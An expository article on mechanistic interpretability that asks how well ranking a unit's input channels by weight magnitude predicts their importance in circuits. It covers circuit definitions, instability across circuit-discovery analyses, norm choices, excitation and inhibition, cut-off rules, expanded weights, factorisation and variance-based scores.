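# Weight magnitude as a predictor of channel importance in neural network circuits

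## Units, input channels and circuits

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights, and a large network has billions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the weights and the values that pass between layers to try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. Much of this work studies one unit at a time. A unit is an element of the network that combines many incoming signals into a single response. Researchers want to know which of those signals account for the response, and they call the part of the network that accounts for it a circuit.

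Each signal that enters a unit passes through its own weights, which can be read from the trained network without running it. Ranking the signals by the size of their weights and keeping the top few therefore looks like an easy way to make a first guess at the circuit. Switching signals off, running the network and recording what changes takes more compute. How well the weight ranking predicts the ranking from these tests depends first on the definitions of unit, signal and circuit.

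The vocabulary comes from work on images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces this work from 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to a series of studies in the online journal *Distill* which argued that networks contain features a person can recognise. In 2020 Chris Olah and his co-workers built on those studies with a research programme called Circuits, which others later extended to language models.

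### How a convolutional unit computes its response

A convolutional network, the classic kind of image network, represents an image as a stack of grids of numbers. A colour photograph starts as three grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer takes the stack from the previous layer and produces a new one. Each incoming grid is called an input channel, or activation map. Each outgoing grid comes from one unit. In a convolutional network, a unit is a filter, which is a set of small grids of weights called kernels, one for each input channel. A kernel is often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights in size.

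To compute the unit's map, the network slides each kernel across its own input channel. At every position it multiplies the weights by the activations beneath them and adds up the products, which gives one new grid per channel. It then sums these grids position by position, adds a constant called the bias, and sets every negative result to zero. This last step has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write out the sum and the bias; with the ReLU added, unit $j$ in layer $l$ computes

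$$A^{l}_{j}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i}+b^{l}_{j}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Here $A^{l-1}_{i}$ is the $i$-th of the $C$ input channels, $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is the kernel between that channel and the unit, $b^{l}_{j}$ is the bias, and $*$ is convolution, the sliding operation just described. The channel's contribution is $w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i}$, the amount it adds to the unit's input on a particular image.

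In a made-up example, a unit has two input channels with 2-by-2 kernels. One channel responds to car windows, and its kernel has weights of 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The other responds to wheels, and its kernel has weights of 0 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. At some position in a photograph of a car, the window channel has activations of 2 and 3 in the top row and contributes 5. The wheel channel has activations of 4 and 2 in the bottom row and contributes 3. With a bias of −6, the unit's input is 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, and its response is 2. In a photograph of a house with the same window activations but no wheels, the input is 5 − 6 = −1, so the response is 0. The weights are the same for both photographs, but the wheel channel's contribution drops from 3 to 0, and the window channel's contribution of 5 goes with a response only in the photograph of the car.

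Two kinds of experiment are common in this literature. Ablation removes a channel's signal by replacing its activations with zeros, their average or some other substitute. Patching replaces a channel's activations on one input with its activations on another input. The channel's effect is the resulting change in the unit's response or the network's output.

A positive weight means that activity in the input channel raises the unit's response, and a negative weight means that activity lowers it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked at units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found that the kernel from an earlier curve unit of the same orientation contains strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, while earlier curve units of the opposite orientation have inhibitory weights. They could tell from the kernels how the units detect curves,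 though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. InceptionV1 often passes a layer's channels through a 1-by-1 convolution, which combines them into fewer channels, before the 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 convolution. To get a single kernel per pair of units, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together. The product leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions, so the resulting weight between two units is an approximation.

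### Two definitions of a circuit

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. A feature is often a single unit, and in a convolutional layer the weight on an edge is a whole kernel. Their best-known example is a car unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, which responds when window features are active at the top of the patch its kernels cover and wheel features at the bottom. Hamblin and colleagues describe the same kind of circuit as three kernels that combine windows, wheels and car bodies in the spatial arrangement of a car.

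This definition specifies what kind of object a circuit is, but not how much of the unit's behaviour it must account for. Hamblin and colleagues raise this problem with the car example. A diagram with three kernels ignores every other connection into the unit, so they ask what justifies choosing these three, and how much of the unit's original response would survive if only they remained. Olah and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a circuit claim is falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, but the definition does not require this test.

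Hamblin and colleagues put the test into the definition. Let $\theta$ be all the weights of the network, $f(\theta;x)$ the unit's response to image $x$, and $D$ a set of images. They look for a copy $\bar\theta$ of the weights, with most entries set to zero, that solves

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{x\in D}\big|f(\theta;x)-f(\bar\theta;x)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}.$$

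Here $\|\bar\theta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, and $\kappa$ is the budget. The last condition says that each weight either keeps its trained value or is set to zero. The remaining weights cannot be retuned, so the circuit must already exist in the trained network. The circuit is the set of weights that best reproduces the unit within a given budget. People often call it "the smallest set of connections that reproduces the unit", but finding a smallest circuit requires lowering the budget step by step and deciding how much distortion is too much.

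Hamblin and colleagues remove whole kernels, which are the edges in their diagrams. They count 12,864 kernels upstream of one unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer and approximate that unit with 13. There are roughly $4\times10^{43}$ ways to choose those 13 kernels, too many to test, so they score each kernel individually and keep the ones with the highest scores. One possible score is the kernel's average absolute weight. Scoring kernels individually assumes that each one's importance can be judged separately from the others.

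### What fixes a given circuit

Both definitions leave several choices to the researcher, so two people who choose differently can find different circuits without either making a mistake.

A circuit that reproduces a unit's response is different from one that reproduces the network's final answer. Hamblin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that fewer kernels in a layer matter for a given feature than for the network's overall objective. How well a circuit reproduces a unit's response also depends on the measure. The same study scores circuits by the correlation between the unit's original activations and its activations in the circuit over 2,000 images, so a circuit that exactly halved every activation would score perfectly. For small sets of strongly activating images, it uses the absolute difference instead, and that circuit would score badly.

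A circuit can classify images more accurately than the network it was extracted from, in which case it does not reproduce the network's behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes from the classifier ResNet-101 and measured how often the network, reduced to that circuit, labelled images of the class correctly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the whole network's accuracy was 7% and the circuits' was 94%. The test may partly explain the gap, since each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, and a reduced network strongly biased towards that class would score well.

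Circuits also differ in depth. The car circuit goes back only one layer, so it does not explain how the wheel and window features are built. Hamblin and colleagues trace circuits back to the pixels, which increases the number of candidate connections. Sorting by weight can mislead in these deeper circuits, because a kernel in an early layer may have large weights but matter little if its signal can reach the unit only through a weak later connection.

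Weights can also be measured between features that are not single units. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, with a single unit as the simplest case. The weight between two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ is $n_1Wn_2^{T}$, where $W$ is the weight matrix between the layers. This is useful when a feature has no unit of its own. InceptionV1 has a car unit, but the next layer has no pure car unit, and the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way of storing more features than there are units. A list of the strongest single channels from that layer into a later unit would consist of dog detectors, and car information could be flowing through all of them.

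A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. When a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single kernel represents 25 connections between meanings, and its magnitude does not indicate which of the 25 it implements.

The circuit extracted for a polysemantic unit also depends on the input images. Hamblin and colleagues studied a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet (a version trained to favour small weights) that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the cylinder images. Each circuit preserved the unit's responses to its own category under heavy pruning, but lost the responses to the other category after much less pruning. The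 two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers. As a control, they split the mixed images randomly into halves, and the circuits extracted from the two halves were much the same. Circuits can also differ when a unit's preferred inputs are related. For a unit that responds to concentric circles, the circuits for two arcs at different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

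### Circuits that change from one analysis to the next

Those experiments used different kinds of input, but recent work finds that the circuit can change even when the inputs are of the same kind. Most of this work is on transformer language models, which have no kernels. Their components are attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks called MLPs, which process each word's information separately. Each component reads from and adds to a shared running total, and an edge in a circuit means that one component reads what another has written. Overlap between two circuits is usually measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

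*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) addresses an earlier finding that EAP-IG, a standard method that uses gradients to score edges, returns significantly different circuits for different samples of sentences from the same source. It tests each sentence template separately, on the grounds that different templates activate distinct circuits. Circuits found in image models vary in a similar way. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), repeated searches for the circuit of an image class in the model CLIP agreed more closely when each search used more images, which suggests that part of the instability is sampling noise.

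Anani and colleagues turn that observation into a procedure. For image networks, they delete each example with probability 0.6, run the search on what is left, repeat this 1,000 times and keep only the channels that the runs select with a frequency reliably above 95%. They prove that, at these settings, the membership of those channels stays the same when one image is added, removed or swapped. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the procedure kept about a third of ResNet-101's channels and reached 95% accuracy by the class-by-class measure described above. The unfiltered circuits reached 83% at their best size, which needed 70% of the channels.

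Circuits with different edges can work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia language models and a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, some filler, then A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits across models, word frequencies and repeated samples. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Circuits from fresh samples of the same band scored 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is not evidence that circuits specialise by word frequency. Edges found for only one band also improved accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

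Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on how it is tested. A strict test keeps only the edges the search selected. A looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Readers need to know which test the researchers used to interpret a claim that a circuit "recovers" a behaviour.

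In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that different analytic choices can produce very different circuits for the same task. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 edges by its count, and tested indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should finish with "Mary". Mahale combined the options for seven analytic choices, including the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the size threshold, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The measure of success influenced such conclusions more than any other single choice.

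These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement because the circuits varied so much in size. About a third had ten edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a pair with those sizes cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001, regardless of the method. Mahale reports that holding size fixed cuts the rate at which two analyses reach different conclusions from 73% to 27%, which is still a lot of disagreement for one model and one task.

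Mahale and Makou and colleagues appear to contradict each other on whether the circuits are interchangeable, but both can be right because they compared different kinds of circuits. Mahale finds that two circuits are hardly more likely than chance to get the same examples right, but that pool includes small circuits with about 51% accuracy, which barely do the task. Nearly all the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared had passed an accuracy check. Mahale's largest circuits reach 95% accuracy and 92% agreement, so they differ mostly in which few examples they get wrong.

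### Why several circuits pass the same test

Papers on circuits seldom state the assumption that there is only one to find, but they imply it by writing "the circuit". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) collects examples of this wording, such as "the curve circuit", and lists 59 circuits for one small example network.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification when every other edge is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty on reusing edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both pick the right name every time. They share 96 edges, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The researchers argue that the number of workable subgraphs grows combinatorially with the size of the model, which makes a unique sparse one unlikely. However, the two circuits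 may not be independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when all other edges are set to zero.

Very small networks show how such ties arise. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one with three hidden units, $v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $v_3=x$, and the output $v_1-v_2+v_3$, which always equals $x$. For inputs between 0 and 1, with removed units set to zero, removing $v_1$ or $v_3$ alone gives 0, and removing $v_2$ alone gives $2x$. Every unit therefore looks necessary, and a search that deletes one unit at a time stops immediately and returns the whole network. Yet $v_3$ by itself reproduces the output exactly, and so does $v_1$. If negative inputs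 are allowed, $v_1$ no longer does, because it returns 0 where the network returns $x$. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1, −1 and 1, so a ranking by magnitude could not separate the units either.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ gives the right output, and so does one containing only $B$. The two are equally small, so looking for the smallest circuit does not decide between them. Interventions show that both are incomplete. If $A$ is set to 0 in the full network while $X$ is 1, the output stays at 1 because $B$ still carries the signal. The circuit with only $A$ predicts 0, and the circuit with only $B$ has no $A$ to intervene on. The circuit with only $B$ likewise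 predicts 0 when $B$ is set to 0, although the full network still outputs 1. Only the circuit with both nodes gets every case right, but a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would never return it.

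## Ranking and selecting channels by weight size

Weight size takes the least computation of the scores that researchers use to judge channels one by one. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this to the fact that it needs no input data, unlike scores that use activations.

Ranking channels by weight size uses no inputs, so the ranking is the same for every input. For the AlexNet unit with separate terrier and cylinder circuits, sorting by weight gives a single list that doesn't show which channels contribute to which response.

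### The procedure

In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues describe the method they used on InceptionV1. The description below spells out the scoring step.

1. Fix the unit. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Choosing a unit fixes the output channel and leaves one kernel per input channel.
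2. Reduce each kernel to a single number, its weight score.
3. Sort the input channels by score.
4. Cut the list at some point and keep the channels above the cut.
5. Find out what the remaining channels detect, and look at their kernels again.

For a unit with 200 input channels and 5-by-5 kernels, the second step turns 5,000 weights into 200 numbers.

The last step is to interpret the selected channels, since their numbers don't explain what they do. The usual tool is feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen channel responds as strongly as possible. Voss and colleagues compare the resulting picture to a variable name that a programmer assigns while reverse-engineering a compiled program. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* makes the same comparison and explicitly does not claim that the picture captures everything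 the channel does.

The score discards position. Two channels that detect windows and wheels could have equal scores, and only their kernels show that the car unit responds to windows above wheels. To show this arrangement quickly, Voss and colleagues visualise the weighted combination of all input channels at each position in the kernel. This method fails when one position responds to several very different things, as it can in a polysemantic unit.

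### Four scores that can disagree

Let $w_{h,k}$ be the weight in row $h$ and column $k$ of a kernel with $K_h$ rows and $K_w$ columns. The common scores are

$$S_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{h,k}|w_{h,k}|,\qquad S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{S_{\text{sum}}}{K_hK_w},\qquad S_{\text{root}}=\sqrt{\sum_{h,k}w_{h,k}^2},\qquad S_{\max}=\max_{h,k}|w_{h,k}|.$$

Researchers measure weight size with either the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Hamblin and colleagues take the mean of the absolute values, while the InceptionV1 tour shows each unit with the earlier units whose weights have the largest L2 norm.

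The mean and the sum give the same order when all the kernels are the same size, as they are for the direct inputs of one unit. The orders can differ when a circuit spans layers with different kernel sizes. For example, a 5-by-5 kernel with every weight at 0.1 has a larger sum than a 3-by-3 kernel with every weight at 0.2 (2.5 versus 1.8) but a smaller mean (0.1 versus 0.2).

The L1 and L2 norms can rank kernels of the same size differently. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with nine weights of 0.1 has a larger L1 norm than one with a single weight of 0.6 and eight zeros (0.9 versus 0.6), but a smaller L2 norm (0.3 versus 0.6) and a smaller maximum weight (0.1 versus 0.6).

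The better ranking depends on the input channel's activations. If the channel is active at strength 1 in all nine positions, the flat kernel contributes 0.9 and the concentrated one 0.6. If it is active in only one position, the flat kernel contributes 0.1, and the concentrated one contributes 0.6 or nothing, depending on the position. The sum therefore suits channels that respond over wide areas, such as texture detectors, and the largest entry suits channels that respond at isolated points. The root of summed squares lies between them. None of these scores accounts for how strongly the channel is usually active, so doubling a channel's activations and halving its weights would halve its score without changing the unit's output.

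The best evidence on how often the choice of norm matters in trained networks comes from work on compressing networks, where engineers remove whole filters and score all of a filter's kernels together. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao et al., 2020) ranked the filters in each layer by both norms and compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in most layers. In one layer of VGG16, the same eight filters ranked weakest under both norms. In a layer of ResNet18, only five of the eight weakest filters were the same, so the norms can disagree about which filters to remove even when the correlation over the whole list is high.

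Huang and colleagues also prove that the two norms become nearly proportional when each filter has many weights and those weights follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. A filter with 256 input channels and 3-by-3 kernels has 2,304 weights, but a single 3-by-3 kernel has only nine, so the proof gives little assurance that the two norms will rank the input channels to one unit similarly.

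Across layers, the two norms can disagree even for large filters because, under the same assumption, the sum of absolute weights grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the root of summed squares grows with its square root. Suppose filters in one layer have 100 weights with a typical size of 0.2, and filters in another have 400 weights with a typical size of 0.08. The sums are in the ratio 20 to 32, which favours the second layer, but the roots are 2 and 1.6, which favours the first. Huang and colleagues found this disagreement when they ranked all the filters in VGG16 together, but found much less in ResNet56, whose layers differ less in filter size.

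### Excitation and inhibition

All four scores use absolute values because a kernel's positive and negative weights would otherwise cancel. A kernel with weights of +1 on its left side and −1 on its right sums to zero, yet it responds strongly to a difference between the two sides. InceptionV1 has many kernels like this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) studies fifteen units in the network's mixed3a layer that respond when one side of a patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. Most of the weights from the earlier layer conv2d2 into one of these units belong to kernels that either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse.

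Ranking channels by absolute weight hides whether each one excites or inhibits the unit. For a curve unit in InceptionV1, the top of the ranking can include both earlier curve units that excite it and opposite-orientation ones that inhibit it. Someone who looks only at the feature visualisations could conclude that the unit responds to both.

Each kernel can be given separate scores for excitation and inhibition. Let $P$ be the sum of its positive weights and $N$ the sum of the sizes of its negative weights. If the channel's activations lie between 0 and 1, its contribution lies between $-N$ and $P$, and the L1 norm, $P+N$, is the width of that range. Ranking by $P$ gives the excitatory channels and ranking by $N$ the inhibitory ones. A channel with both kinds of weight can appear in both lists, which shows that its effect depends on position. Hamblin and colleagues colour each connection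 in their circuit diagrams by the average sign of its weights, which would not show that a kernel excites on one side and inhibits on the other.

Inhibitory channels can also be part of what a unit detects. Unit 314 in layer mixed3b detects double boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it at some orientations and inhibit it at others. The researchers interpret the inhibition as a sign that the object must continue in that direction without a boundary.

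Selecting the top channels from a single list of excitatory and inhibitory channels can leave out one sign entirely. Suppose a unit has twenty excitatory channels that each score 1.0 and forty inhibitory channels that each score 0.5. Excitation and inhibition both total 20, but the top twenty channels are all excitatory. A circuit with only those channels would respond to many images that do not activate the full unit.

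Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, guard against this in AlexNet by ranking and removing positive and negative connections separately. They also changed how they divide the removals among layers. With both changes, their circuits for the 1,000 ImageNet categories needed 6% of the network on average and were 2% more accurate than the whole network. It is unclear how much of this comes from separating the signs, because the result combines the two changes. They also scored connections using activations and gradients, so the result supports separating the signs but does not test weight size.

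### Where to cut the list

After sorting channels by weight size, researchers commonly keep a fixed number of channels, every channel above a threshold, or enough channels to reach a given share of the total weight. These rules select similar channels when a few have much larger weights than the rest, and different channels when the weights decrease gradually.

Two made-up units each have ten input channels, with scores that add up to 20. Unit A has scores of 9, 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Unit B has scores of 2.2, 2.1, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8.

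| Rule | Channels kept for A | Share of A's weight | Channels kept for B | Share of B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 channels | 3 | 90% | 3 | 32% |
| Scores above 1.95 | 2 | 85% | 7 | 72% |
| At least 80% of total weight | 2 | 85% | 8 | 82% |

Showing a fixed number of channels is convenient for diagrams, and the Circuits researchers often show five or six per unit. However, this hides the fact that most of unit B's weight is in other channels. With a threshold, a small change can greatly alter the selection when scores are close together. Raising the threshold from 1.95 to 2.05 cuts unit B's list from seven channels to three. Selecting channels by their share of the total score adapts to each unit, but the result depends on how the score is defined. Unit A's top two channels hold 85% of its total score, or 99% if the scores are squared first, so researchers who claim that a circuit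 contains "most of the weight" should specify how they measured it.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem of close scores with a layer whose four filters have norms of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. The first is the smallest, but the difference is too slight to justify removing it. If the norms were 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, the fourth would be the clear choice. By their formulas, if all the weights in a layer came from the same bell-shaped distribution, the L1 norms of 3-by-3 kernels would typically differ from their average by about 25%, and those of filters with 2,304 weights by under 2%. A channel whose kernel norm is 25% above average is therefore unremarkable, unlike one whose norm is five times the average.

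Using one threshold for several layers is also a problem, because typical weight sizes vary from layer to layer. In ResNet56, filters in the first stage have much lower scores than those in deeper layers, so a network-wide threshold removes the first stage before anything else. Huang and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores within layers or guaranteeing every layer a minimum number of filters. The same precaution makes sense for a circuit that goes back to the pixels, since it carries no signal if one of its layers is empty.

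Hamblin and colleagues test 13 fractions of kernels kept, from 99% down to 0.1%, and plot how well the circuit reproduces the unit at each one. The plot shows whether the unit's behaviour degrades suddenly or gradually, which a single cut-off would not show. They give a score of zero to every kernel that cannot reach the unit, so a fraction of 0.1 means a tenth of the kernels that feed the unit directly or indirectly.

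Researchers can also fix a group of input channels and rank the later units that those channels feed. Of the twenty mixed3b units with the largest L2 norm of weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. The researchers call boundary detection by far the main use of these detectors, but the count alone supports a weaker claim, since the other twelve units do something else.

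### The long tail of small weights

Every selection rule leaves out some channels. Voss and colleagues write that they generally looked at the largest weights, and that below these there tends to be a long tail of small ones, which at some point become impractical to examine. They don't know how much these small weights matter, but suspect it could be a good deal because of polysemantic units. The connections behind such a unit's rarer responses may be small, and selecting by size would discard them first.

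The effect of the tail depends on whether its small contributions add up or cancel, as well as on its size. Suppose a unit has five channels that each contribute 1 on some image, and 190 channels that each contribute either 0.05 or -0.05. If the small contributions all have the same sign, their total size is 9.5, nearly twice the total of the large ones. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.7 in size. The weights are equally large in both cases. Whether the small contributions mostly have the same sign on real inputs depends on which channels are active together.

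Some evidence suggests that the tail of small weights matters little for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following the algorithm they had read from the large weights, and report that the result significantly mimics the original units. This supports their view that the large connections matter most for these units, but curve detectors are among the clearest features in the network, and polysemantic units could be very different. Voss and colleagues hope that training networks to have few weights will shrink the tail, though they call it speculative to draw conclusions about ordinary networks from such networks.

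### Expanded weights

So far the ranking has covered only channels that feed the unit directly. In InceptionV1 these are often the outputs of a 1-by-1 convolution, which researchers call a bottleneck. Since each bottleneck channel compresses a lot of information, it is often polysemantic, and a ranking of bottleneck channels is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore rank the channels of the wide layer before the bottleneck, using the multiplied-out kernels. If $r_{b,i}$ is the weight from wide channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $b$, and $v_{j,b}$ is the kernel from $b$ to unit $j$, the expanded kernel is

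$$w^{\text{exp}}_{j,i}=\sum_b r_{b,i}\,v_{j,b}.$$

Voss and colleagues use the term expanded weights for any such product, including products that skip over a full layer of units. (Research on transformers uses a similar product, called a virtual weight.) They compute expanded weights by replacing every non-linear operation in the network with the closest linear one and then taking gradients through it, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the software stores the weights.

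Expanded weights can reveal a pattern that the direct weights obscure. Unit 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre, and its five strongest inputs from mixed3a distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights to conv2d2, one layer further back, show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

In the high-low frequency study, the researchers acknowledge that multiplying the weights without the ReLUs is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour. They use the product as a guide to what would happen if the units in between were active. This guide fails when the image determines which of those units are active.

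Ranking channels by expanded weight can miss channels that matter. One example is unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite this unit whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. High-frequency channels excite most of these detectors on one side and inhibit them on the other. In a simplified version with one high-frequency channel, detector $L$ has a weight of +1 to the channel on the left and −1 on the right, detector $R$ has the opposite weights, and the boundary unit has a weight of +1 to each detector. Summed over the two detectors, the expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0 on the left and −1 + 1 = 0 on the right, so every weight score puts the channel at the bottom of the list.

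The actual unit's response depends entirely on the channel. With texture on the left only, $L$ receives 1 and $R$ receives −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the boundary unit responds with 1. With texture on the right only, the roles swap and the response is again 1. With texture on both sides, both detectors receive 0, so the boundary unit's response is 0. Adding texture on the right therefore raises the response when the left is smooth and lowers it when the left is textured. The expanded weight averages these two effects, which cancel. Voss and colleagues report this pattern for channel 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, though its influence cancels out in the expanded weights to unit 345.

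Adding up the positive and negative products separately, as the high-low frequency study does for its own connections, partly solves this problem. In the simplified example, this gives 1 of excitation and 1 of inhibition on each side, so the channel returns to the top of both lists, although the lists do not show when each effect applies. Voss and colleagues also suggest finding the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two units, taking the gradient on a particular image, or collecting gradients over many images and factoring them into the main cases. These methods depend on inputs, so they are less simple than ranking by weights alone.

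### Factorising the weights

Instead of choosing some channels and dropping the rest, a researcher can group channels whose kernels have similar shapes. A common method is one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. Let $W_{p,i}$ be the weight from channel $i$ at position $p$, where $p$ runs over the positions in the kernels of one or more units. The method approximates this table with a few factors,

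$$W_{p,i}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}S_{p,k}\,C_{k,i},\qquad C_{k,i}\ge 0.$$

The number $C_{k,i}$ specifies how much channel $i$ belongs to group $k$. It cannot be negative, so a group never consists of one channel minus another. The spatial weights $S_{p,k}$ can have either sign and show where the group excites or inhibits.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* factorised the connections into six of these units and obtained two groups. Feature visualisations showed generic fine texture for one group and generic smooth texture for the other. In tests on artificial patterns, each group's response depended on frequency and very little on orientation. All six units use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements, which is a much shorter explanation than six lists of channels. InceptionV1's bottleneck may contribute to this result, because the product of a 1-by-1 and a 3-by-3 convolution already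 has much the same form as the factorisation. Similar groups appeared in other networks without this bottleneck, so they are unlikely to be only a result of the architecture.

Factorising still requires a cut-off. The five channels shown for the high-frequency group in conv2d2 have loadings $C_{k,i}$ that fall from 0.93 to 0.55. For the low-frequency group they fall only from 0.44 to 0.34, so there is no obvious reason to stop at five. The number of groups $r$ must also be chosen. Voss and colleagues note that very few groups can often explain much of the variance in the weights, but variance measures weight size, so a good fit can still miss a small connection that matters to the unit's response.

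They also list three drawbacks. A group can be harder to understand than a single channel, and it can itself be polysemantic. For a boundary detector, for example, the basic version of the method puts detectors for both directions of frequency change into one group. The groups also do not line up with the ReLUs, which act on each channel separately, so a researcher cannot treat a group as switching on or off as a whole. Finally, the method describes each unit's weights in terms of different groups, so it is difficult to combine the explanations of many units into a picture of the network without converting the groups back into channels.

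## When a large weight means a large effect

These rankings and groupings use only the weights, but the effect of removing a channel also depends on how much its activations vary across inputs. A short derivation shows when the weights alone are enough to predict this effect.

Take a unit with input $z=\sum_i w_i a_i+b$, where $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, for now a single number. Replacing $a_i$ with its average $\mu_i$ on every input changes $z$ by $w_i(\mu_i-a_i)$. This change is zero on average, so its typical size is the root of its mean square,

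$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[w_i^2(a_i-\mu_i)^2\big]}=|w_i|\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the channel's activation. If every channel has the same standard deviation, ranking by absolute weight gives exactly the ranking by effect on the unit's input. If the standard deviations differ, it may not. A channel with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4 has a typical effect of 2, twice that of a channel with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

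Ranking by weight puts two channels in the wrong order only when the channel with the smaller weight has the larger activation standard deviation, and the ratio of the standard deviations exceeds the ratio of the weights. Weight ranking therefore works best when the weights differ much more across channels than the standard deviations do. Suppose a channel's weight is unrelated to its standard deviation, and let $s_w$ and $s_\sigma$ be the spreads of $\log|w_i|$ and $\log\sigma_i$ across the unit's channels. The correlation between log weight and log effect is then $s_w/\sqrt{s_w^2+s_\sigma^2}$. This is 0.71 if the two spreads are equal and 0.89 if $s_\sigma$ is half of $s_w$.

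A channel that never varies has no effect by this measure, whatever its weight. If its activation is always 2 and its weight is 5, it always adds 10, and adding 10 to the bias would do the same. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) use this fact to compress networks in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*. They train a network until some channels give constant outputs, then delete those channels and adjust the biases of the layers they feed.

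Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, also replace activations with their averages and move the averages into the next bias. They rank neurons by activation variance alone, so a neuron that varies a lot but has tiny outgoing weights would rank high under their method and low under a weight score. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a score that multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. With a single unit downstream, this score is $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, the square of the typical change above, so the two rank channels in the same order.

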